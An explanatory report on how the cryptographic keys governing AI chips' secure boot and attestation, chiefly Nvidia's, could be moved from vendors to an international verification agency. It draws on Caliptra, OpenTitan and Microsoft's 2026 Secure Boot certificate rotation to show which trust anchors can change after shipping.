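# Moving control of deployed AI chips' keys from vendors to international bodies

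## What does it mean to hold the keys to an AI chip?

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Most AI chips in large data centers are graphics processors (GPUs), and most of these GPUs come from the American company Nvidia. Recent chips of this kind also contain a few small security processors. When the chip powers on, they check the digital signature on its firmware, the low-level software that controls the rest of the chip, and start the firmware only if the signature is valid. On request, they also produce a signed report identifying the chip and its firmware.

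Both functions rely on cryptographic keys, and today the vendor holds the ones that matter. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would work only if a national regulator or an international body ("the agency" for short) held some or all of these keys. What such a handover would involve depends on what each key does.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

The owner of a digital signing key signs messages with a private key, which they keep secret, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. The US government's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (NIST, 2023) sets out the usual procedure. The signer runs the message through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, and then computes the signature from that hash and the private key. The checker hashes the message again and uses the public key to test whether the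 signature is valid for that hash. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly construct data to fit a given hash or find two different pieces of data that share one. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of the private key signed this message and that nobody has altered it since.

A valid signature doesn't show who holds the key. As NIST points out, anyone with a mathematically sound key pair could sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. Certificates fill this gap. A certificate is a small file, signed by a certification authority, that ties a public key to a named owner. To check it, the checker needs the authority's public key and a reason to accept that key. The reason may be another certificate from a higher authority, and so on upward. The chain must end at a trust anchor, which is a public key that the checker accepts without proof because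 somebody installed it beforehand.

There are broadly two ways to change whose signatures a device accepts. The old owner can give the private key to the new one, which is easy, but the old owner may have kept a copy. Alternatively, somebody can replace the public key on the device. This makes old copies of the private key useless, but it requires write access to the memory that holds the public key.

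### From power-on to a signed report

For a chip's own firmware, that memory is in the chip. *Mjolnir* (2026), a paper on finding bugs in security firmware, describes the standard arrangement, called secure boot. Code in read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture, checks the signature on the first piece of firmware with a public key stored in the same memory or in fuses. Each piece then checks the next before starting it. A fuse is a one-time-programmable bit, which can be set once and never reset. To save fuses, designers often store only a hash of the public key and ship the key itself with the firmware. The small part of the chip that starts first, checks all later code and guards the device's secrets is called the root of trust.

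Secure boot happens inside the chip, so a remote party learns nothing from it. Attestation lets that party check which firmware the chip started with. As the chip starts, it hashes each piece of firmware and signs the hashes, called measurements, with a key that no other device has. A remote verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with a published list of good ones, called reference values. The verifier can also send an unpredictable number (a nonce) for the chip to include in what it signs. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), which sets out internet engineers' common vocabulary for attestation, explains that the signature must be newer than the nonce, so nobody can pass off an old report as current.

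Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, followed this path on a real chip, Nvidia's H100. Nvidia publishes few details, so they worked from patents, the open parts of the driver, intercepted traffic and a forum post by an Nvidia engineer, and some handoffs inside the chip remain unclear. In outline, this is what happens in the chip's protected mode:

1. Read-only code in a small security processor checks the signature on that processor's firmware. On boards that carry a separate security controller, the controller checks it too.
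2. The Nvidia driver, running on the host computer, passes in the first firmware for the GPU's control processor, together with its hashes, public keys and signatures. The security processor verifies the signature and only then lets the firmware run.
3. This firmware loads a larger program that manages the GPU, verifies it and starts it.
4. The GPU mixes a secret from its fuses, unique to that chip, with measurements of its firmware, and derives an attestation key from the mixture. Different firmware gives a different key. The chip's permanent identity key, which Nvidia burned in during manufacturing, signs a certificate for the attestation key.
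5. A verifier, in this case a program on the machine that wants to use the GPU, collects five certificates, which lead from the attestation key up to a root certificate that Nvidia signed itself. It throws away the root it received and substitutes its own stored copy, so that a tampered driver cannot slip in a false one. It then checks the signatures and queries an Nvidia service to see whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
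6. The verifier fetches the report, which holds 64 measurement records under the attestation key's signature.
7. The verifier downloads Nvidia's reference values for that driver and firmware version, checks the signature on those as well, and compares. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. If everything matches, the user can release it for work.

On Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, the GPU releases the session keys for its encrypted links only after the attestation chain has passed, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Whoever checks the attestation has to rely on the vendor throughout. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls Nvidia's mechanisms strong but notes that they require trust in the vendor's key hierarchy. It proposes identifying individual chips by their timing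 behavior instead, which requires no vendor key.

### Four powers under one name

Nvidia has four roles in that sequence: it signs the firmware, is the root of the chip's certificate chain, publishes the reference values, and runs the service that reports revocations. People who talk about "the keys" to a chip usually mean all four together, which is natural while one company does everything. A transfer requires separating them.

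| Power | What its holder decides | Where it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware signing | Which code the chip will run | In the chip, against an anchor in read-only memory or fuses |
| Attestation root | Which chips count as genuine | At the verifier, which stores the root certificate |
| Reference values | Which firmware counts as good | At the verifier, which compares measurements |
| Revocation | Which keys and certificates no longer count | At the verifier for certificates, in the chip for firmware keys |

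Engineers' terms for attestation already separate most of these. Birkholz and colleagues define an Endorser, who vouches for devices, a Reference Value Provider, who supplies the known-good measurements, and a Verifier Owner, who sets the verifier's rules. They expect that a manufacturer will typically fill the first two roles, but the architecture doesn't require this. The scheme has no separate role for firmware signing, because attestation concerns what a verifier may conclude about a device, not what the device will run.

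Suppose the agency takes over only the reference values. It approves firmware version 6, which logs large training runs, and leaves version 7, which doesn't, off its list. The vendor signs version 7 anyway and ships it to a favored customer. The customer's chips start normally because the signature matches the anchor in their fuses. A genuine report from one of these chips would contain the wrong measurements, and the agency would notice. But the vendor still controls the attestation root, so it can issue a certificate for a key on an ordinary server. The server can then sign reports that list version 6 and pass every check. If the agency also held the attestation root, it could shut out the forged reports, but the chips would still run version 7.

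If the agency held only the firmware signing key, it could sign its own version 8 with better logging, and the chips would run it. But verifiers that use the vendor's reference values would not recognize the new firmware's measurements, and the vendor could revoke the certificates of every chip that had installed it.

Birkholz and colleagues warn that without an intact chain of custody for public keys, attackers can get an endorsement for a key they control. Their warning is about outsiders, but whoever holds the attestation root, which would include the agency, can also deliberately endorse a key they control.

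Three of the powers act mainly on the verifier's side, which makes them easier to move. Verification authority, the power to decide which chips and firmware count as genuine and approved, requires the attestation root and the reference values, and somebody could change both without altering the fuses in any chip. Birkholz and colleagues describe verifiers that store the keys of particular devices directly, and owners of many devices who run their own Endorser. Before a verifier accepts a device's key directly, however, the verifier's owner has to establish that the key belongs to a sound device, either by checking with an existing Endorser or by analyzing the device's security. An agency that compiled its own register of chips would therefore have to rely at first on the vendor or a laboratory.

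Reference values are also limited, because a hash identifies a piece of firmware exactly but reveals nothing about what the firmware does. Most of the relevant Nvidia software is closed, as Gu and colleagues complain, so an agency that approved measurements without reading the source code would be relying on the vendor's description of it.

To catch violations, the agency needs verification authority and a guarantee that chips will produce reports. If its job is to make violations impossible, it needs the authority to sign firmware, because a restriction on the chip would be implemented in firmware.

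### Why anyone would want to move them

The case for moving the keys starts from a familiar problem in arms control. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot tell whether their rivals are doing the same, since one-sided restraint could leave them behind. They need a way to check that both sides believe. A chip's signed report could provide this, but it is only as believable as the company behind it, and that company is subject to some state's law. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that the leading firms in the chip supply chain are mostly located in countries allied with the United States. A Chinese official who accepts an Nvidia attestation is relying on a firm that the US government can give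 orders to. An American official looking at a report from a Huawei chip would have the same worry about the Chinese government.

Existing plans for checking chips do little to ease this concern. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) survey methods that could be ready within about a year to enforce American export controls. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, exporters or accredited auditors would do the checking. They add that the same mechanisms could help monitor future international agreements. That seems technically right, but a state subject to the export controls has good reason to want a different checker.

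Proposals for such agreements differ in how much they depend on the keys. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have a treaty body choose the verification methods and would require chips to be switched off wherever those methods cannot give enough assurance. If the body relied on attestation, a vendor could cause another country's data centers to be shut down just by revoking their chips' certificates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a firmware update that would let chips train only models approved by an international authority and would protect against a return to older firmware. Whoever signs the firmware would have to cooperate for as long as the rule is meant to last.

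*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that a trusted third party would ideally inspect the chips and share only its broad findings, but that a body all the major powers would trust is extremely hard to find or create. It instead proposes putting a second, openly designed processor next to each AI chip in a tamper-proof case, and letting anyone from the chip's owner up to a "quorum of states" set the rules this processor enforces. In one version, the processor blocks the chip unless it receives a firmware update every three months or so. Somebody has to sign those updates, so there is still the question of who controls the private key, and under what rules.

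Some ways of checking an agreement don't involve the vendor's keys. Baker and colleagues count six largely independent layers of verification, including network taps, power sensors and whistleblower programs, and only one consists of features built into the chip. They also doubt that the security features of current chips would withstand a determined state. But the on-chip layer offers the closest view of what a chip is computing. For this layer, they note that the vendor approves the firmware in typical designs. Where the vendor is not trusted, they write, it might be "feasible to transfer approval authority to a chosen Verifier (via cryptographic key revocation)".

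The remark is a footnote to the word "approved" in the paper's account of secure boot, so it concerns firmware signing. It leaves out the step of giving the verifier a working key. Revoking the vendor's key doesn't transfer its authority to anyone else, and a chip that has lost its only accepted key will not run new firmware from anybody. For a transfer, the chip must already contain a second key that belongs to the verifier, or still be able to accept one. Once a chip has left the factory, whether it can accept one depends on what its fuses still allow. The attestation root, the reference values and the power to revoke would have to be transferred separately. The footnote leaves open whether anyone can do all this for millions of chips already in use and prove to a rival state that the vendor has kept nothing back.

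## Who holds those keys in the chips running today?

Nvidia holds all four powers over its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and over the Blackwell chips that followed. What Nvidia has published about Vera Rubin, the newest generation, fits the same pattern. Some of these powers would be much harder than others for someone else to take over.

### Who can sign the firmware

The first processor to start on these GPUs is a small security processor that Nvidia calls the Foundation Security Processor. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, it runs from read-only memory as soon as the GPU has power and has finished its own secure boot by the time the driver loads.

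The driver then supplies the public key along with the next piece of firmware. Anyone could sign their own firmware and enclose the matching key, so the check is useful only if the processor also compares the enclosed key with a value already in the chip, such as a hash in its fuses. The kernel documentation doesn't cover this step. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), mentions a key fused onto the GPU but doesn't describe how Nvidia has laid out the fuses. It does state that the GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

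Even less is publicly known about other parts of the chip. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) could not find out how Nvidia installs or updates the firmware on SEC2, a processor that decrypts incoming data in the chip's protected mode. They speculate that another processor checks the firmware's signature with a public key in hardware or one-time-programmable memory. Nvidia's patents identify SEC2 as the processor that produces the attestation report, but a company presentation identifies the Foundation Security Processor. The agency's engineers would need Nvidia's internal documents just to list the keys they had to replace.

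Some boards also carry a second security chip outside the GPU, called the external root of trust. It controls the board's flash memory and updates to it, according to an answer in the developer-forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* This chip and the GPU both check the Foundation Security Processor's firmware, so the agency could install its own version only if both accepted its signature. Gu and colleagues identify the H100's external chip as a controller made by Microchip rather than Nvidia. It still guards Nvidia's firmware, so the company that makes a root of trust need not be the one that decides what it accepts.

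### The certificate tree

The attestation root is easier to replace, because much less of it is in the chip. Of the five certificates that a verifier collects for an H100, only two come from the GPU, those for its identity key and its attestation key. The driver supplies the other three, called Provisioner, Model and Root. Another authority would first have to confirm that the identity key belonged to a real GPU, but it could then sign a new certificate for that key and give it to its own verifiers without changing anything in the chip.

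Nvidia's documents on the switch trays of its GB200 systems give the most detail about who keeps the signing keys. These trays contain the switches that connect the GPUs, and each tray has a standard security chip, a Trusted Platform Module, with its own identity key. Nvidia lists three levels of authority above that key. The top level is the Nvidia Identity Root, which a service named ISS ORCA stores and manages. The second is an intermediate authority that Nvidia keeps at its headquarters. The third certifies the individual devices, and there are multiple instances of it for each manufacturing facility.

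Layering keys this way is ordinary practice because it lets the root key stay locked away while factories sign certificates. But it complicates a transfer, because verifiers accept a factory authority's certificates for as long as they accept the root above it. If the agency received only the root key, the keys at headquarters and in the factories could still certify new devices. The agency could revoke those intermediate authorities, but every device they had certified would then fail the check unless the agency had first issued it a new certificate. The agency would therefore need to take over or retire the whole tree of keys.

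Nvidia's certificates also form more than one tree. Nvidia's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* puts a different authority, the Nvidia Platform Identity CA, above the intermediates for "VR NVL" switch trays, where VR presumably stands for Vera Rubin. The files that contain reference values have their own certificate chains, which a verifier completes with a separate stored root.

Nvidia apparently does not hold each device's private key. Nvidia states that in its switch systems, only the attesting part holds and can use that key. If this is right, Nvidia can't sign a report in the name of a switch tray already in a data center, but it can still certify a new key for a device that doesn't exist.

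For external roots of trust, Nvidia does not support adding a certificate from the agency alongside its own. In the March 2026 edition of the manual for its network hardware, Nvidia (2026) states that all of them come with certificates under an Nvidia root: "Alternative, non-NVIDIA provided attestation certificates are not supported."

The technology doesn't require this restriction. Nvidia's programmable network card, BlueField-3, keeps Nvidia's chain in certificate slot 0 and lets customers install their own chains in additional slots, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. With an extra slot, any verifier can get the agency's certificates from the device itself. This is mostly a convenience, because the agency could also keep the certificates on its own servers. Nvidia's refusal to support other certificates on the external roots of trust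 is therefore less of an obstacle than it sounds, since it only means that the devices won't supply the agency's certificates.

### Reference values and revocation

Only Nvidia can write its list of reference values, which anyone can download. A wiki page of the IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, describes how the service works. A user requests a list of identifiers, one for each release of software such as a GPU driver, a GPU's startup firmware or a network card's firmware, and then requests the file for the release they need. The page's example is the file for one firmware version of a network card called ConnectX-7. It contains five measurements and points to the certificate of the Nvidia key that signed it. The certificate is valid from 2025 to the end of 2039, and a verifier has to check one of two Nvidia addresses to find out whether Nvidia has withdrawn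 it.

Intel's documentation (2026) includes a sample attestation result for Blackwell GPUs. Each GPU's certificate chain expires on the last day of the year 9999, which is effectively never. The certificates behind the reference values for the driver and the startup firmware expire in December and October 2027, respectively. If Nvidia stopped renewing those certificates, even without revoking anything, the GPU would still count as genuine, but a verifier that enforced the dates could no longer confirm that its firmware was good.

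When Nvidia does want to revoke a device identity certificate, it uses an online service that gives the certificate's current status, its *API Documentation* explains. That status has an effect only if the verifier acts on it. Nvidia's own attestation software has a setting for this, according to a readme file reposted by the security company Socket. By default, a GPU fails if Nvidia has suspended the certificate behind its reference values (put it "on hold"), but whoever runs the verifier can turn this off and let the GPU pass.

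### What a local verifier replaces

Most customers don't need to run these checks themselves. Nvidia offers a remote attestation service that receives the GPU's report, compares it with the reference values and returns a signed result. In doing so, Nvidia collects the customer's IP address and the GPU's identity. An agency that relied on the service would therefore be giving Nvidia a running record of its inspections.

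Getting the verdict from another company doesn't necessarily avoid this. Intel's attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, can check a protected virtual machine and its Nvidia GPUs together. It verifies the Intel processor's evidence itself, but by default it sends the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's service and copies Nvidia's verdict into its own signed result. If Nvidia's service is down during a combined check, Intel issues no result at all.

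The alternative is a local verifier, a program that does the comparison on the customer's own machine. It replaces only the call to Nvidia's attestation service. The program still fetches the reference values and revocation status from Nvidia, according to Intel and to Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier*. For sites without an internet connection, Nvidia sells or licenses a product called Trust Outpost, which keeps copies of both on the premises. Access requires an agreement with Nvidia, according to its *Customer-Managed Attestation*. A site that cuts itself off from Nvidia will miss any revocations issued after its copies were made.

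The agency could also supply its own policy file to Nvidia's command-line tool and choose the addresses from which the tool fetches reference values and revocation status, according to Nvidia's documentation. A new address changes who delivers the files, but they must still carry signatures that trace back to the Nvidia root stored in the verifier. For the verifier to accept the agency's own list of approved firmware, the agency would have to add its own root there too. This is probably not hard, since Nvidia describes its attestation software as open source, and the GPU could not detect the change.

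Until it had done this, the agency would depend on Nvidia's terms of service. Nvidia forbids production use of the research and development version of its attestation services, and customers need its written approval to use the results to develop competing products. The agency would therefore need a proper contract, which the US government could presumably order Nvidia to end.

| Power | Key behind it | Holder today | Who could replace the holder |
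|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware signing | The private key whose signatures the GPU and any external root of trust accept | Nvidia | Nvidia, by handing over the key; anyone else only if the chip can accept another key |
| Attestation root | Root, intermediate and factory keys | Nvidia | Whoever runs a verifier, after establishing which device keys are genuine |
| Reference values | Keys that sign the published measurements, under a separate root | Nvidia | Whoever runs a verifier, by storing another root and signing a new list |
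| Revocation of certificates | Keys behind the status service | Nvidia | Whoever runs a verifier, by consulting a different list |
| Remote verdicts (a service that combines the last three) | The key that signs the verdicts | Nvidia | Whoever receives the verdicts, by running a verifier instead |

In the last four rows, the replacement works only for the verifier that makes it. A bank that checks its rented GPUs with Nvidia's service would keep doing so, whatever list the agency stored on its own machines. The agency's list would affect only people who agreed to use it or whose governments required them to.

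### Other makers

Even if Nvidia transferred all its keys, the agency would still rely on Intel or AMD for evidence about the computer that feeds work to a Hopper or Blackwell GPU. The protected mode on these GPUs works only with a host processor from Intel or AMD that has a similar mode, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. Intel warns that a GPU on its own is not a complete protected environment and that the host processor's attestation establishes trust in it.

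AMD, Google and Huawei also design AI chips, and an agreement that left them out would leave many AI chips uncovered. Each company has its own firmware and security design, so a route that works on an H100 may not exist on an AMD Instinct, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend. The agency would have to fill in the table above separately for every maker.

Google has run most of its TPUs in its own data centers and rented out time on them, whereas Nvidia sells most of its chips to other companies. So the company that gives up a TPU's keys would often also be the company under inspection. It would have physical access to the chips and an interest in the result of the inspection, so the agency would have more reason to worry that it had kept copies of the old keys.

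### Fleet Intelligence and the American audits

The US government already uses Nvidia's power to decide which chips are genuine. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it will require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Customers use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs so far.

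The requirement is new. Installing the tool was optional when Nvidia introduced it, according to the hardware news site Wccftech. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the wider package is a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The package came one day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress over reports that advanced Nvidia chips had reached China.

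At a Senate hearing on December 3, Huang said he believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his written testimony, he presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He conceded that no company can stop smuggling alone and promised to share information with the US government.

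The tool is built on the services described above. A customer installs a small program on each machine. Daily or on demand, the program collects a signed report from the GPU and sends it to Nvidia's remote attestation service, which compares the report with Nvidia's reference values and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia says the program only reads data and can't change the machine's settings, and has published the source code so that customers can check.

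The tool has some obvious gaps as a way to catch smugglers. Attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The tool also monitors Hopper GPUs, but without the cryptographic check, so a dishonest operator would have more room to fake the data. Location is a weak point on every generation because the hashes in a firmware report don't show where the chip is, so the country has to come from another source. A smuggled GPU without the program installed sends no data. At most, an auditor could notice that a chip is missing from the buyer's inventory, and only if the buyer had enrolled it.

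The audits are still the closest thing in operation to what an international agency would do. Nvidia has not had to give the Bureau any keys for them, and its announcement doesn't mention direct access to the service. The customer shows the auditor a result, and the auditor accepts Nvidia's judgment that the chip is genuine and its firmware approved. American officials can accept this because they can summon Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, if they doubt him. Other governments lack that power over the company, and Chinese regulators have publicly voiced suspicions that its chips contain backdoors. These governments would probably want someone other than Nvidia to issue the result before they accepted it.

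## Which parts of a chip's trust can be changed after it has shipped?

Public documents on Nvidia's GPUs don't describe the fuse layout, so the best guides to what is possible are two open-source designs. OpenTitan is a small security chip, and Caliptra is a root of trust that chip designers can build into larger data-center chips. In both designs, some parts are permanent once the chip leaves the factory, while others can be changed as easily as any file.

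| Part | What can change after shipping | Who has to cooperate | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM and its signature algorithms | Nothing | Nobody can help | Not applicable |
| Fused hash of the vendor's keys | Nothing useful, since burning more bits only spoils the hash | Nobody can help | No |
| Spare key slots | A new key, if the factory left a slot writable | Whoever signs the current firmware | No, but a later revocation can cancel the key |
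| Revocation bits | The withdrawal of a key | Whoever controls fuse-burning, usually through signed firmware | No |
| The device's fused secret | Nothing, though some designs let the owner add a second secret | The chip's owner | No |
| Updatable firmware | All of it | The holder of an accepted signing key and the machine's operator | Yes, unless the update also raises a version counter in fuses |
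| Certificates stored on the device | New certificates for the same device key | The issuing authority and whoever controls the firmware | Usually |
| Trust lists kept by verifiers | Everything | Whoever runs the verifier | Yes |

Verification authority depends mostly on the parts that are easy to change. Firmware signing depends on the hard ones.

### Why a fuse can revoke a key but not replace it

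A fuse starts as a 0, and burning it permanently changes it to a 1. The industry group CHIPS Alliance maintains the Caliptra design. Its specification, *Caliptra*, has the factory burn a single 384-bit hash of a list of vendor keys into fuses. The list has four elliptic-curve keys, plus either four or 32 keys of a newer type that should withstand quantum computers. Each firmware release includes the full list. According to CHIPS Alliance's description of the ROM, the ROM hashes this list and stops if the result doesn't match the fuses. It then checks that nobody has revoked the keys that signed the release. The vendor must therefore choose every signing key it will ever use on a chip before that chip ships.

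The agency could not feasibly find a list of its own whose hash could overwrite the old one. About 192 of the old hash's 384 bits are already 1 and cannot go back to 0, so the new hash would need a 1 in all of those places. The chance that any given list's hash meets this condition is about 1 in 2<sup>192</sup>, or less than 1 in 10<sup>57</sup>.

Revoking a key only requires burning a fuse, which turns a 0 into a 1. Caliptra has one revocation bit for each vendor key, and software can burn these bits in the field. Replacing a key requires enough unburned fuses to store the new key or its hash, and ROM code that will read them.

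Caliptra has one large blank space of this kind, an optional second field for a hash of the owner's keys. If the agency filled it, the chip would refuse to start any firmware that the agency hadn't signed, and its attestation reports would show whose key was in the field. But the chip would still require the vendor's signature as well. The agency would get a veto over new firmware without being able to install any of its own. (Some chips designed to change owners go further and let a new owner's key replace the old one for the later stages of firmware.)

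### A chip with four key slots

OpenTitan stores the vendor's public keys themselves, in four slots for elliptic-curve keys and four for post-quantum keys. Each slot is blank, provisioned or revoked, and can move only forward through those states, according to OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)*. The ROM accepts only provisioned keys.

The factory locks the memory that holds the keys but leaves each slot's state unlocked so that software can change it later. A slot that leaves the factory empty will therefore stay empty, even though its state is "blank". The factory could apparently put the agency's key into a slot and leave the state blank, so that software could activate the key years later. OpenTitan's documents don't discuss this use, and it wouldn't help with chips that have already shipped.

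A more flexible chip might have four slots, with the vendor's keys A, B and C in the first three and the fourth empty and still writable.

1. Key A leaks. The vendor signs a new firmware release with key B, waits until the chip has started from it, and then burns the revocation bit for A. If it burned the bit first, the stored firmware would fail the check the next time the chip started.
2. States agree that the agency should sign firmware. The vendor signs an update with key B that writes the agency's public key into the fourth slot and marks it as provisioned. The agency can't do this alone, because only firmware that the chip already accepts can write to the slot.
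3. The agency installs firmware signed with its own key. The chip still accepts B and C, so the vendor could replace this firmware at any time.
4. The agency's firmware burns the revocation bits for B and C. Every copy of the vendor's private keys is now useless on this chip.
5. The agency's own key leaks, and there is no slot left for another. The agency can leave the leaked key in force, or revoke it and lose the chip.

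If the agency revokes its key, the chip will probably keep working until it restarts, because the ROM checks signatures only at startup. The ROM will then find no acceptable key and halt. Any repair would have to arrive as firmware, which nobody can validly sign anymore, so the owner has to buy a new chip.

Whoever can burn revocation bits can destroy a fleet of chips, so CHIPS Alliance requires chip makers to control who may burn fuses in the field, but lets them choose the method. In OpenTitan, a firmware stage signed by the vendor must lock the fuses before the owner's code runs. This prevents sabotage, but it also means that revoking the vendor's keys requires software the vendor has signed.

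The real OpenTitan design has less room than the example. One of its four slots is for testing and chips returned for repair, which leaves three for normal use. If all three hold vendor keys, the agency's only option is to take over one of the vendor's private keys and have the others revoked. The vendor might have kept a copy of the key the agency takes over.

It's also unclear how well revocation works on OpenTitan chips already in use. The root-key document says the states can still be updated in the field, but OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes revocation as protecting only devices made after a leak becomes known. The agency would want to see step 4 work on real chips before relying on it.

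### Secrets and version counters

Caliptra derives a chip's permanent identity key from a random secret in its fuses, and CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that this key cannot be renewed. The specification allows a machine outside the chip to generate the secret during manufacturing. A vendor that kept copies of these secrets might be able to impersonate every chip it had sold.

Caliptra leaves two blank 16-byte slots that the chip's owner can fill with new random data. At the next reset, the chip mixes this data with the factory secret to derive a second identity key, which someone who knows only the factory secret can't compute. Inspectors could burn in the new data on site, record the new key, and from then on accept only reports that trace back to it.

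International bodies would have to closely supervise the replacement of a chip's identity key. The old key vouches for the new one, so anyone with the factory secret could vouch for a fake. The chip also has only two slots, and a previous owner may have filled both.

Firmware is easy to upgrade or downgrade until somebody raises the version counter. In Caliptra, this counter consists of 128 fuses, and the chip rejects firmware with a version number lower than the counter's. The agency could use the counter to stop a data center from returning to firmware that predates an agreement, but the counter would not stop the vendor from signing newer firmware.

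### Replacing the 2011 Secure Boot certificates

The largest field test of changing trust anchors took place on PCs in 2026. Microsoft called it the first global large-scale certificate update to Secure Boot, the feature that checks a PC's startup software before Windows loads. Microsoft issued the original certificates in 2011, and they began to expire in late June 2026.

These certificates are in rewritable memory, unlike a GPU's fused hash. *How secure boot and trusted boot can be owner-controlled*, an essay on giving device owners control of their own keys, describes the usual arrangement, in which the PC's startup firmware can lock a region of storage until the next reset, so that any change to it needs the firmware's approval.

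Microsoft replaced three certificates with four, according to its *Keeping the enterprise secure by default* (2026). One of the original three authorizes changes to the lists of accepted and revoked keys, and another covers Windows' own startup software. The third covers startup software from other companies, and Microsoft replaced it with two certificates.

Most PCs received the new certificates through ordinary monthly Windows updates. But only a PC's manufacturer can authorize changes at the root level, according to Microsoft's guidance for owners of blocked PCs (Microsoft, 2026). Some PCs also needed new firmware from the manufacturer before they could take the certificates. Microsoft updated the PCs in stages. Its rollout log (Microsoft, 2026) dates the first batch of "High Confidence" devices to January 13, 2026, and a further batch to February 10.

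The best figures come from Microsoft's own fleet of about 500,000 Windows devices. A pilot on around 35,000 of them succeeded 95% of the time. The company began the full rollout in February 2026 and had updated 86% of the fleet after 70 days. By August it had updated 97%, with a failure rate below 1%. Microsoft described the remaining devices, roughly 15,000 including meeting-room systems and virtual machines, as the hard part.

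Most organizations would probably do worse, since few have access to the engineers who wrote the update. Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) gives no count for PCs in general, mentioning only that "a fraction of devices" may need firmware from the manufacturer first. PCs running Windows 10 or older get no new certificates unless their owners have enrolled in extended support.

Some updates failed for technical reasons. In July, Collins (2026) reported in *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* that Microsoft had stopped the update on certain PCs because of a fault. According to Microsoft's guidance, it has paused the update on some PCs until a known problem is fixed, while others can't take the automatic update because of their hardware or firmware. In the second case, the manufacturer may have ended support for the model or be unable to supply the firmware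 it needs.

All the 2011 Windows Secure Boot certificates had expired by late October, according to *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (Maldonado, 2026). In November, one PC owner got past a stuck update by revoking a 2011 certificate, but wrote that the PC would never pass the final check (Tittel, 2026, *Revoking P16 CA-2011 Breaks Secure Boot Stalemate*).

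Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says that PCs that missed the update still start normally and receive most Windows updates, but can't get new protections for the startup process. So a PC still accepts an expired certificate at startup. An agency that added a new trust anchor without removing the old one would leave the vendor's key in force.

The agency's task would be easier than Microsoft's in one respect, because AI data centers use far fewer models of hardware than the world's PC owners do. It would be harder in other ways, because Microsoft was moving from its own old keys to its own new ones, with years of notice and manufacturers who wanted the update to succeed. An arms-control agreement may also need more than 97%, since the remaining 3% of a fleet of one million GPUs would be 30,000 chips, enough for a large training run.

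The certificates that secure the channel for delivering new keys can also expire. According to Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027*, some of the certificates that let PCs recognize genuine Windows Update servers expire in May and June 2027, and administrators will have to update some versions of Windows themselves.

### Leaked Boot Guard keys

Many of the same PCs have a trust anchor that nobody can replace. Intel Boot Guard checks the PC's first firmware before Secure Boot begins. The PC's manufacturer generates the key for this check and burns a hash of it into fuses in the Intel hardware. In 2023, a ransomware group published files stolen from the PC maker MSI, including private keys for Boot Guard.

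MSI could not give the affected PCs a new root key, because their fuses still held the hash of the old one. Anyone who has such a key and can write to a PC's firmware storage can install firmware that passes the check, for as long as the PC exists. According to the essay on owner-controlled boot, a leak of this kind may be impossible to repair "without replacing all devices recognising that key".

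A vendor that secretly keeps a copy of a transferred key can do the same things as a thief who stole it. If the chip has no spare slot, the agency has no more options than MSI did.

### Algorithms fixed in ROM

Spare key slots don't help if the signature algorithm becomes insecure. The boot ROM can't be changed, so if it can check only elliptic-curve signatures, it will never accept a key of another type.

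A large enough quantum computer could work out an elliptic-curve private key from the public key, which would let an attacker sign firmware as the vendor or the agency. Using a newer algorithm in later stages of firmware wouldn't help, because the attacker would replace the first stage and remove the later checks.

Newer designs require two signatures, one elliptic-curve and one post-quantum, so an attacker has to break both. OpenTitan's documentation lists its post-quantum algorithm as SLH-DSA on the page about root keys but as ML-DSA-87 on the page about secure boot. A manufacturer has to choose the algorithm before production, because the ROM can't change afterward. Caliptra's ROM supports both ML-DSA-87 and LMS, and a pair of fuses that software can burn in the field selects between them.

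LMS is unusual in that each key can make only a fixed number of signatures. With Caliptra's settings the limit is 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, so the vendor's 32 keys allow about a million in total. This is plenty for firmware releases that go to every chip. If the agency instead signed a separate firmware image for each chip, one round for a fleet of a million GPUs would use up nearly all of those signatures. The signer must also never use the same part of an LMS key twice, which makes it risky to keep working copies of the key in several places.

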